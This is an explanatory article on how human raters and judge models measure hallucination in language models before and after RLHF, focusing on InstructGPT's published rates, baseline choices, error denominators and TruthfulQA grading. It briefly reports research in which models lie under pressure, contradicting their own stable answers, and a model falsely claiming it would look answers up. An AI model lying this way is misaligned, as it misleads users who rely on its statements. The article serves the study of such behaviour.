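# Human-rated hallucination and factual accuracy of language models before and after RLHF

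## Training stages and the ways fabrication is counted

Language models sometimes write fluent statements that are false or have no basis in the document a user gave them. Researchers call this hallucination; "fabrication" and "making things up" mean much the same. Developers train many chatbots using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage in which people choose between a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they chose. Several developers have paid people to check whether a model fabricates less after RLHF than before. Their results depend heavily on which earlier version of the model they compared it with and on what they counted.

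### From base model to RLHF

Training starts with a base model, a network that has learned only to predict text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is the base model in much of the early evidence. A base model continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a request. Given a French prompt for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments instead of a story. This example comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained with RLHF.

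Base models also fabricate for a statistical reason. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a base model that fits its training text well must make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Its error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model's expected error rate on birthdays is at least about a fifth.

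In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to sample prompts and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and the demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts.

RLHF then trains the model on scores instead of examples to imitate. Raters (called labelers in OpenAI's papers) ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. In the last step, the language model writes answers to more prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. A KL penalty, subtracted from the reward, grows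 as the model's word choices drift from those of the fine-tuned model it started from, which limits how far training can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The reward model predicts what raters like, not what is true, so the effect of RLHF on fabrication depends largely on whether raters notice false statements and mark them down. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness in the training comparisons, and reversed that order only for the final evaluation.

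"Before RLHF" can mean the base model or the SFT model. A comparison with the base model measures the effect of all the human data, including the demonstrations that taught the model to answer at all, while a comparison with the SFT model comes much closer to isolating the effect of the reward model and reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's best-known result, a fall in made-up information from 41% to 21% on tasks with a source text, uses GPT-3, a base model, as its baseline. Short descriptions of training tend to leave out this distinction. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, describes text prediction followed by RLHF and does not list SFT as a separate stage.

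Even the SFT baseline differs from the model that RLHF started from. Ouyang and colleagues trained the baseline for 16 passes over the demonstrations, but they began reinforcement learning from a different SFT model, trained for two passes with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in. They also tested GPT-3 with a prefix of examples that nudged it into following instructions, which gives a third version of "before" and a fairer comparison for the base model. For GPT-4, OpenAI's safety analysis compares the released model with an early version already fine-tuned to follow instructions, because the outside experts who tested GPT-4 had found the base model hard to use.

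### What counts as a fabrication

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* defines two kinds of hallucination. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when the model is told to use only a given text and adds information that is not in it. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world, made without reference to any such text. Whether a statement is a closed-domain hallucination depends on the given text, not on whether the statement is true. For example, if a model summarises an article about a bridge and adds the year the bridge opened, which the article never mentions, the summary contains a closed-domain hallucination even if the year is right. If the article gives a wrong year and the summary repeats it, the summary misinforms the reader but contains no closed-domain hallucination.

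Other papers make a similar division under different names. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) separates faithfulness errors, which involve the supplied text or instructions, from factuality errors, which conflict with checkable knowledge of the world. Kalai and colleagues mention intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or outside reality. These categories do not match exactly (an addition to a source need not contradict it), so rates reported under different names are only loosely comparable.

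A rater can settle a closed-domain case by reading the source, but has to look for evidence on an open-domain claim or judge it by plausibility. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that there is no clear statistical reason for closed-domain hallucinations to occur, since a developer who can verify them against the source can also filter them out. Both kinds occur in ordinary use. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 replies from real conversations with 25 models and found 251 with a hallucination. Of those, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the user's input and 9 with the earlier conversation.

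None of these definitions depends on whether the model had learned the correct answer. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. A system that believes a superstition and repeats it is honest but not truthful. Truthfulness is easier to check because it doesn't require a theory of what it means for a machine to believe something.

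Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness rather than honesty because measuring honesty would require comparing the model's output with its belief about the correct answer, and they saw no way to read beliefs out of what they called "a big black box". They assessed truthfulness by measuring made-up information in closed-domain tasks and by using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They conceded that these two measures capture only a small part of what people mean by truthfulness.

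Researchers have since used a model's stable answers as a workable substitute for its beliefs. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, then ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms to see whether its answer is stable. They count a lie if the statement made under pressure contradicts the stable answer. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A stable answer is arguably a thin notion of belief, but the result is enough to rule out treating a truthfulness score as a measure of honesty.

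A model may give a false answer even when it has the relevant fact. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description containing one decisive detail and had them choose between two similar scientists. Many wrong choices occurred even though the model answered questions about the relevant details correctly in isolation. Training could therefore reduce errors by getting the model to use facts it already has, without adding new ones.

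### Errors, abstentions and denominators

For questions with a single right answer, every reply is correct, wrong or an abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer. Hence:

accuracy + error rate + abstention rate = 100%

The error rate here is wrong answers as a share of all questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, treats this figure as the rate of hallucination. The alternative is the error rate when answering, which leaves abstentions out of the total:

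error rate when answering = wrong ÷ (correct + wrong)

*FactNet* (2026), which tests models with questions drawn from a large database of facts, uses this second denominator, the number of questions attempted, and also calls the result a hallucination rate. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, report the complement, the share of attempted questions answered correctly. On their test, SimpleQA, the two measures can differ widely. Claude 3 Haiku answered 19.6% of all questions wrong and GPT-4o 60.8%, but among the questions each model attempted, Haiku got about four in five wrong and GPT-4o about three in five.

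An invented example shows why this matters for training. A model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. After training, it declines to answer 30 of the questions it used to get wrong and 10 it used to get right. It has learned no new facts. The table compares it with two other models whose errors also fall to 30.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
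| Before training | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Declines 30 it got wrong and 10 it got right | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50% |
| Declines half of all questions at random | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| Learns 30 more answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30% |

A developer could truthfully say that errors had halved for any of the last three. The error rate when answering distinguishes the model that declines at random, because that model's rate stays the same. But this rate is no better as a sole measure, because a model that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 99 would have an error rate of zero. Evaluating a model requires at least two of the three shares, from which the third can be calculated.

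Whether the model in the second row is worse than before depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, the model's score falls from 40 to 30 when wrong answers carry no penalty, and rises from −20 to 0 when each one loses a point. Kalai and colleagues generalise this by choosing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for an error. A model with probability *c* of being right can then expect *c* − (1−*c*)·*t*/(1−*t*) points from answering, which is positive exactly when *c* exceeds *t*. With *t* = 0.9, an error loses nine points, and a guess made with less than 90% confidence loses points on average. Under plain right-or-wrong grading, *t* is zero, so a guess can never score worse than an abstention.

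Developers can deliberately adjust how readily a model says "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for that response during reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers substantially without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. The reward came from an automatic check rather than human preferences, but raters who like or dislike "I don't know" unintentionally adjust a similar reward.

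Hedging, meaning qualifications that weaken or avoid a definite claim, fits the three categories badly. SimpleQA marks an answer wrong if any part of it contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively. For example, an answer is wrong if it names the right footballer but adds that the model thinks, without being sure, that another man scored too. A vague but true answer, such as "in autumn" when the question asks for a date, would fall under "not attempted". TruthfulQA is more lenient. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, and allows expressions of uncertainty. A model that says "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful by that definition, so the benchmark also grades whether each answer is informative, meaning that it tells the asker something relevant.

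Because a long answer may contain a dozen claims, researchers must also choose whether to count errors by reply or by claim. The response-level rate is the share of replies with at least one false claim. The claim-level error rate is the share of all claims that are false. If each claim independently has probability *p* of being false, a reply with *n* claims contains at least one falsehood with probability 1 − (1−*p*)^*n*. At *p* = 5%, that is 23% for five claims and 64% for twenty. A model can therefore lower its response-level rate substantially just by writing shorter replies, even if its claim-level rate stays the same.

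The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, on ChatGPT production traffic with browsing enabled. A slightly smaller share of o3's claims were incorrect (12.7% against 12.9%), but a larger share of its responses contained a major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). Despite its worse response-level rate, o3 made more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8).

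### Comparing like with like

A fair before-and-after comparison needs the same prompts for both models, raters who do not know which model wrote each answer, and a record of each model's abstentions and answer lengths.

A fair comparison needs identical prompts, but those prompts can still favour one model. Ouyang and colleagues took their main test prompts from customers who were using early InstructGPT models. They acknowledged that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because those customers wrote instructions and GPT-3 works better when given text to continue. They therefore also collected preference ratings on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

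Hiding the model's name guards against bias from raters who expect the newer model to be better. Raters can still recognize a base model from its output, for example when it answers a question with three more questions. Blinding probably works better between an SFT model and its RLHF successor, because both write like assistants.

*HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, found that Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet had low rates of factual hallucination but tended to give more partly false answers than GPT-5 and o3. The Claude models also wrote longer answers, averaging 25 and 22 words, compared with 8 and 5 for the OpenAI models. These are different models from different companies, so length may not be the whole cause. The same uncertainty applies to any before-and-after result in which the trained model writes longer or shorter answers than its baseline, and resolving it requires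 a word count or a count of claims.

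## InstructGPT: made-up information in tasks with a source text

The claim that RLHF halves fabrication is based on the drop from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT that Ouyang and colleagues reported. OpenAI also published a rate of about 8% for the SFT model, so the RLHF model fabricated more than twice as often as the SFT model.

### How OpenAI collected the ratings

OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose them with a screening test aimed mostly at sensitive content. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked model outputs, wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt they could spot offensive speech. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, so a candidate who overlooked obvious errors might have done badly. But no part of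 the test specifically covered checking a summary against its source.

Customers had typed the test prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. Ouyang and colleagues divided the data by customer, so nobody whose prompts were used in training also supplied test prompts. Customers often reuse templates, so a model could otherwise do well on familiar ones without having learned anything general. The test set had 3,196 prompts, fewer than two per customer on average.

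Raters gave each output a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about it, including whether it contained a hallucination. They then ranked all the outputs for the same prompt. Under the written instructions, a truthful summary does not make up details missing from the input, and outputs should not invent context. For example, a polite reply to an email should not say that the sender is free next weekend if the user never said so.

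Because the label is yes or no, a summary with one wrong figure counts the same as one that is entirely invented. The published rates therefore give the share of responses labeled as having any hallucination, which tends to rise with response length. Two raters agreed on which of two outputs was better about 73% of the time, but the paper doesn't report an agreement figure for the hallucination label.

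OpenAI tested models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). At each size it compared GPT-3, GPT-3 with a prefix of examples, the SFT model and two versions trained with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues combined the three sizes in the main results because they had too few labels to report each one separately.

There were few labels partly because customers seldom asked for tasks with a source text. Summarisation (4.2%), questions about a supplied text ("closed QA", 2.6%) and extracting information from a text (1.9%) together made up 8.7% of the customer prompts that OpenAI gathered for its reward model. Open-ended writing made up 45.6%, and questions without a source text another 12.4%.

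These categories only roughly match the set of prompts on which a closed-domain hallucination is possible. Rewriting a formal letter in a lighter tone also depends on a supplied text, but OpenAI counted rewriting separately. Its examples of closed QA include a multiple-choice question about the shape of the earth, which has no source text. Raters also tagged 11.8% of the test set, or about 377 prompts, directly as closed-domain. The hallucination rates may be based on fewer prompts, because OpenAI changed the rating form during the project and raters did not fill in every field for every prompt.

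Raters could feasibly check these outputs. The average summarisation prompt was 424 tokens (words or pieces of words), or a little over 300 words, so a rater could read the whole source in a couple of minutes.

The study's hallucination rates thus cover at most roughly an eighth of the test prompts. They don't measure how often InstructGPT invented a book title or a historical date when a customer asked a question without supplying a document. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), left out this restriction and said that the new models "make up facts less often" than GPT-3.

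### Two sets of published rates

The announcement, dated 27 January 2022, included a table with all three training stages. The paper gives numerical rates only for GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and shows the SFT model's rate as a bar in a chart.

| Raters' judgement | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains made-up information (announcement) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Contains made-up information (paper) | 41% | chart only | 21% |
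| Appropriate for a customer assistant (announcement) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

InstructGPT's rate of made-up information was 58% lower than GPT-3's according to the announcement's figures and 49% lower according to the paper's. The phrase "about half as often" comes from the paper's figures. InstructGPT's rate was 2.2 times the SFT model's using the announcement's figure for InstructGPT (17.2%), and would be 2.7 times using the paper's (21%).

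The gap between 17.2% and 21% is too large to come from rounding, and neither document explains it. Ouyang and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the results by model size, but that appendix covers how well reward models predict the choices of other raters. The results by size are in the next appendix, in another chart without printed numbers.

There are a few possible explanations, none confirmed. The paper and the announcement may use different batches of ratings, although GPT-3's rate is the same in both. The 21% may also include a different mix of models. Ouyang and colleagues trained one version with reinforcement learning alone and another that also trained on ordinary text during that stage. They normally call only the second version InstructGPT, but in places they credit the fall in hallucination to "PPO models", named after the reinforcement learning algorithm that both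 versions used.

The announcement's table is a little unclear about which models it covers. According to a note under the table, the results combine all model sizes. But the three toxicity scores (0.233, 0.199 and 0.196) are identical to the paper's scores for the 175-billion-parameter models alone, under an instruction to be respectful. The note may apply only to the two rows based on customer prompts, which would remove the contradiction.

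In a footnote, OpenAI said that the models available through its API were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback with a slightly different method. So the 17.2% and 21% figures were not measured on the exact models customers were using.

InstructGPT made up information much less often than GPT-3 and much more often than the SFT model, whichever figure is right.

### What the comparison with GPT-3 measures

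Some of GPT-3's 41% probably reflects a failure to do the task. One of the paper's sample prompts contains a news passage about unemployment and asks for one bullet point on a positive trend and one on a negative trend. GPT-3 instead continued the article, adding statistics on long-term unemployment and a quotation from an economist, none of which was in the passage. These additions are made up, but continuing a text is ordinary behaviour for a base model.

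InstructGPT wrote the two bullet points, but one said that recent job gains were greater than in earlier months, when according to the passage the pace of gains had slowed. Even the contractor's example answer gave the earlier number of jobless claims as 860,000 instead of 866,000. These outputs are illustrations and were not counted in the measured rate. The researchers picked five of 15 prompts to show a range of tasks, and did not select among the outputs.

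GPT-3 can use a source text well when the format makes the task obvious. Ouyang and colleagues also ran their models on three reading-comprehension benchmarks, in which each prompt has a labelled passage, a question and a space for the answer. Some SQuAD v2 questions have no answer in the passage, and the prompt included an instruction to reply "Not in background" in those cases. QuAC has a series of connected questions about each passage, and DROP has questions that require counting or comparison. A program scored each answer out of 100 by how many words it shared with a reference answer. The scores below are for the largest models, with no worked examples in the prompt.

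| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | Reinforcement learning alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| QuAC | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

GPT-3 beat InstructGPT on all three and beat the SFT model on two. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that human feedback made the model five points, let alone twenty, better at sticking to a passage in general. A more likely explanation is that GPT-3 often did not follow the instructions customers wrote, and off-task answers tend to contain information that is not in the source.

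The best check on this would be GPT-3 with the prefix that encouraged it to follow instructions. Raters labeled those outputs for hallucination, but the paper shows the rate only as a bar in a chart. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to the prefixed version 71% of the time, so the prefix closed some of the gap in overall preference. Preferences also changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, so prompt style does not fully explain the preference for InstructGPT. But these results measure overall quality, and raters can strongly prefer a model that is no more faithful to its sources.

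The headline comparison still holds, because a customer who gave instructions to GPT-3 and then switched to InstructGPT would have seen far fewer made-up details. But most of that improvement could have come from learning to do the task at all, and the SFT model had already learned that from demonstrations.

### Whether RLHF made fabrication worse

RLHF may have made hallucination worse, which is a natural reading of the 7.8% and 17.2% in the table and the conclusion some readers have drawn. There are several reasons to be cautious about it, starting with the limited amount of data.

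Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many outputs each rate is based on. They say the yes/no labels outside their main chart were too rare to give statistically significant differences between models. This implies that the hallucination label, which is in the chart, did give a significant difference, but their text discusses only the comparison with GPT-3.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the number matters. If raters judged *n* independent outputs from each of two models, and found rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference is:

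√[ *p*₁(1−*p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1−*p*₂)/*n* ]

A difference of about two standard errors or more is conventionally considered unlikely to be due to chance. The table shows the results of applying the formula to the announcement's rates. The sample sizes of 50 and 200 are invented, and 377 is the estimate above for all the closed-domain test prompts.

| Outputs per model (hypothetical) | SFT against InstructGPT | GPT-3 against InstructGPT |
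|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 standard errors | 2.8 standard errors |
| 200 | 2.9 standard errors | 5.5 standard errors |
| 377 | 3.9 standard errors | 7.6 standard errors |

With 50 outputs per model, the improvement over GPT-3 would be fairly reliable, but the deterioration from SFT could easily be noise. With 200, both differences would be reasonably reliable. The real outputs were probably not independent, since three sizes of the same model may all make errors on the same difficult passage. If so, 200 outputs carry less information than the formula assumes. Giving both models the same prompts, however, makes the comparison more precise.

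My guess would be unhelpful here, since the missing number decides the matter.

A bigger problem is the mismatch between the SFT model that raters judged and the one that OpenAI trained further with reinforcement learning.

| | SFT model that raters judged | SFT model that became InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the demonstrations | 16 | 2 |
| Ordinary pretraining text | none mentioned | 10% of the mix |
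| Basis for choosing the final version | reward model's score | prediction error on demonstrations and ordinary text |
| Published hallucination rate | 7.8% | none |

The 7.8% is therefore not a "before" measurement, and the model that reinforcement learning started from has no published hallucination rate. Reinforcement learning would have cut the rate by nearly half if it started at 30%, but doubled it if it started at 8%.

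The starting model may have kept more of GPT-3's behavior, since it was trained on only two passes over the demonstrations, with some ordinary text mixed in. But the models seem to have learned quickly from the demonstrations, since their ability to predict unseen ones was already getting worse after one pass. Ouyang and colleagues also tried starting models with one or two passes and different amounts of ordinary text. The choice made little difference to the quality scores after reinforcement learning, but they don't report how it affected hallucination.

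Some information about raters' preferences reached the SFT baseline, which is meant to represent training without them, because OpenAI kept the version that scored best with the reward model. The effect was probably small, since OpenAI used the reward model only to choose among finished versions.

Reinforcement learning was also not the only thing that happened between the starting model and InstructGPT. The training maximised, on average, the following quantity:

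reward − *β* · log(*π*_RL / *π*_SFT) + *γ* · log *π*_RL(ordinary text)

The first term is the reward model's score for an answer, and the second is the KL penalty. *π*_RL is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, *π*_SFT is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and *β* was 0.02. The penalty kept InstructGPT near its starting model, which was different from the SFT model that raters judged. The third term rewards the model for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data, with *γ* set at 27.8. OpenAI used eight pieces of this text for every answer that the model wrote during this stage.

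OpenAI added the third term because reinforcement learning alone had worsened performance on the reading-comprehension benchmarks and some others. The term could plausibly have increased or reduced fabrication. Training on web text might bring back GPT-3's tendency to continue an article instead of summarising it, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture may encourage unwanted behaviour present in the pretraining data. But this training clearly helped on the benchmarks. On SQuAD v2, the model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 14 points below the SFT model, while InstructGPT scored 2 points above it.

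Those benchmark scores are the paper's best support for the view that reinforcement learning itself made the models worse at using a source. The version without ordinary text mixed into its reinforcement learning scored below the SFT model on all three benchmarks. Some of the drop may be due to wordiness, though, because the scoring method penalises extra words, so a correct answer in a full sentence scores lower than the same answer in two words.

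Wordiness could also explain part of the gap in the raters' labels. About 89% of the training demonstrations answered prompts that contractors had written themselves, and half of those demonstrations were 18 tokens or shorter. A model trained 16 times on this material probably learned to be brief. In a separate test, the models continued sentences that might lead to toxic text. The SFT model's continuations were the least toxic, but raters also liked them least, and Ouyang and colleagues thought this could mean that the model wrote "very short or degenerate responses".

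The paper doesn't report average answer lengths for the three stages, so the rates can't be corrected for length. If every claim in an answer had the same independent chance of being made up, InstructGPT's answers would need only about 2.3 times as many claims as the SFT model's to produce the whole gap. With a 2% chance per claim, for example, 8% of answers with four claims would contain made-up information, compared with 17% of answers with nine claims.

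In another of the paper's samples, InstructGPT makes up information by adding detail. The prompt asks for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini that gives hardly any quantities. The contractor's answer simply lists nine ingredients, while InstructGPT's list includes eight zucchini, a pound of ground beef and eight ounces of mushrooms. It also starts with a baking time and temperature that the recipe does not mention. A strict rater would have to mark these additions as made up, though a shopper might well prefer the more detailed list.

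OpenAI's instructions for the training comparisons put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, so the reward model could give a high score to an answer with useful but unsupported details. The SFT model, which was trained on demonstrations, was less exposed to this pressure.

Even with the reversed order in the final evaluation, raters were supposed to favour an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. The change probably did not favour one model over another in the hallucination label, which raters assigned by answering a separate yes/no question about each output. However, OpenAI trained InstructGPT towards a different standard from the one it used in testing. Training comparisons that put truthfulness first might have produced a hallucination rate below 17.2%, though OpenAI did not run that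 experiment.

Even under the stricter instructions, raters preferred InstructGPT to the largest SFT model in 73% of comparisons. These comparisons covered all kinds of prompts, most of which had no source text. InstructGPT also scored twice as high as the SFT model on TruthfulQA in OpenAI's table. On both measures, the order of the two models differed from their order on hallucination.

The study therefore does not establish whether reinforcement learning increased fabrication. InstructGPT's higher rate is a reason to suspect that it did, especially given how the raters made their training comparisons. To find out, OpenAI would have had to run the same evaluation on the two-pass starting model and record the length of every answer.

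## TruthfulQA graded by people and by a judge model

In its announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI also reported results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions whose questions come without a source text. InstructGPT scored nearly twice as high as GPT-3 when a language model graded the answers, but the gain was smaller when people graded them. Most later TruthfulQA comparisons of models before and after RLHF use no human grading.

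### What the questions test

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracy theories. They were looking for "imitative falsehoods", their term for false answers that a model gives because people often write them. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3 answered that it can help, which is a myth.

Other errors, such as GPT-3's mistakes in multiplication, come from learning the training text badly, and a larger model should make fewer of them. But a larger model may do worse on popular myths because it has learned them more thoroughly. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, a smaller GPT-3's answer was that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest one's answer was seven years of bad luck. The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful, although they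 did better than the smaller ones on control questions, which had the same form but asked about ordinary trivia.

TruthfulQA is a natural test for RLHF because training a model to predict human text rewards it for repeating a superstition, but a rater who knows better can mark that answer down. Lin and colleagues suggested RLHF as a possible remedy.

The researchers wrote TruthfulQA's questions in two steps, with the largest GPT-3 as their target. They first wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tested them on GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them on the model. More than half of the benchmark therefore consists of questions chosen because GPT-3 did not reliably get them right, which matters whenever GPT-3 is the "before" model.

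### How people grade the answers

In TruthfulQA, a claim counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even though it is true within astrology. In the original study, the three authors graded every answer themselves, giving each a truth score between 0 and 1 and counting it as truthful if the score passed 0.5.

TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false, even when the model might in some sense know the answer. Lin and colleagues had no systematic way to find out whether it did. The most useful single figure is therefore the share of answers that are both truthful and informative.

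The two figures can be far apart, as they are in the human grades for the largest GPT-3. The cautious prompt tells the model to take questions literally, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain.

| Who answered | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, ordinary prompt | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, cautious prompt | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| A person with internet access | 94% | 87% |

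The cautious prompt nearly tripled the share of GPT-3's answers that were truthful, without any additional training. But the share that were both truthful and informative rose by only three percentage points, so most of the improvement came from uninformative answers. If a developer reports only truthfulness after RLHF, a gain could have the same cause.

Human grading also involves judgement calls, especially for models trained to act as assistants. Evans, Lin and Hilton described some in a forum post in February 2022. An Anthropic model often began by saying that it would look the answer up, which was strictly false because it had no web access. They overlooked this unless the model went on to make a concrete false claim, such as inventing a quotation from a web page. InstructGPT often said that a question was hard to settle because the answer depended on several factors. They counted that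 as false if those factors did not really make the question hard. Careful graders could easily disagree on such answers, so a model that gives more of them will have a less certain score.

### The judge models and the multiple-choice version

Grading 817 answers by hand for every model is slow, so Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to label answers to TruthfulQA questions as true or false. Its training data included about 6,900 reference answers they wrote and 15,500 model answers they graded. They trained a second model in a similar way to judge informativeness.

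TruthfulQA tested GPT-judge by training it on three families of models and comparing its labels with human ones on the fourth. The paper summarises the judge's accuracy as 90–96%. Accuracy was 96% for the largest GPT-3 with the ordinary prompt, but fell to 80% with a prompt that produced longer answers. People rated 35.7% of those longer answers truthful, while GPT-judge rated 40.5% truthful. The informativeness judge also did poorly on the longer answers, agreeing with people on 86.2% of them, when calling every answer informative would have agreed on 87.0%.

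A judge's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to whether it favours one model. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time and people would rate 25% of a model's answers truthful. If all the judge's mistakes are false answers marked true, its score for the model will be 35%. If the mistakes cancel out, it will be 25%. This bias can differ between models, so a comparison before and after RLHF may measure a change in the judge's mistakes as well as the change in the answers.

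The multiple-choice version needs no judge. A program gives the model each question with one reference answer at a time and records the probability the model assigns to that answer. In the original paper, the score is the total probability of the true answers divided by the total probability of all the reference answers. A common alternative has one true answer per question and counts how often the model assigns it the highest probability. Random guessing would score 22.6% on that version. The model writes nothing in either version, so both measure something rather different from what a chatbot user sees.

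### How InstructGPT's gain shrank

OpenAI published these TruthfulQA scores in January 2022:

| GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

InstructGPT's score is 1.8 times GPT-3's, which fits the statement that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often". The announcement did not say that the scores came from a judge model.

Evans, Lin and Hilton did say so in their post the following month. They had graded a random subset of InstructGPT's answers by hand and got lower results than OpenAI did. Hilton also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

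Evans and colleagues suggested a reason for each judge's error. InstructGPT often adds caveats, and answers with caveats were more often true in the truthfulness judge's training data, so that judge may have learned to treat caveats as a sign of truth. InstructGPT also writes long answers that usually mention something concrete about the topic, even if they don't assert it, which may have led the informativeness judge to rate them as informative. Evans and colleagues called these findings preliminary and were waiting for a full set of human grades.

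RLHF may have made this problem worse by encouraging the kind of hedging that the judge wrongly scored as truthful. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward "epistemic humility", or admitting uncertainty, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedges too much.

The paper that followed in March 2022 used human grades. It describes InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 in truthful and informative answers as "small but significant", though the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The paper shows the grades in a bar chart without printed values, so it gives no exact figure for the improvement.

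If people graded all 817 answers from each of two models, and both had true rates near 25%, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 percentage points. A gain of between four and five points would then be statistically significant. The real gain may have been larger, but a gain reported only as "significant" could be this small.

The introduction of the March paper still said that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. It added that the results were equally strong on questions not selected against GPT-3, but the results section said the improvement on those questions was a couple of points smaller. The version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, says only "more often". Ouyang and colleagues thank Evans and Lin in its acknowledgements for pointing out that the automatic metrics overstated the gains.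 People who cite the factor of two are therefore citing a figure that came from the judge model and does not appear in the published version.

### Why the SFT model did well on one test and badly on the other

On tasks with a source text, the SFT model made things up least often of the three, but on TruthfulQA it did no better than GPT-3 in OpenAI's January table. More detailed scores from the judge models, in the paper's appendix, help to explain this. The first two columns of figures below add up to the truthful score, and the third contains everything else. All rows are for the largest models.

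| Prompt | Model | Truthful and informative | Truthful, uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-3 | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| Ordinary | SFT | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| Ordinary | Reinforcement learning alone | 75.2% | 0.3% | 24.5% |
| Ordinary | InstructGPT | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |
| Cautious | GPT-3 | 24.2% | 19.6% | 56.2% |
| Cautious | SFT | 20.6% | 64.6% | 14.8% |
| Cautious | Reinforcement learning alone | 58.8% | 35.6% | 5.6% |
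| Cautious | InstructGPT | 31.5% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

With the ordinary prompt, the SFT model gave far fewer false answers than GPT-3, but almost all of the difference was made up by truthful but uninformative answers. Such answers would also reduce hallucinations on a task with a source text, because a short or vague answer has little room for invented details, so the two results may have the same cause. The raters' hallucination label had no check for empty answers, which get no credit under TruthfulQA's second grade.

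This explanation is tentative because it relies on the judges. The SFT model wrote in a plainer style than InstructGPT, so the bias towards caveats and length may distort its scores less. InstructGPT's 68.9% and the 75.2% for reinforcement learning alone are the least trustworthy figures in the top half of the table. The judges rated nearly every truthful answer from these two models as informative, as one would expect if they rated answers as informative because they were long.

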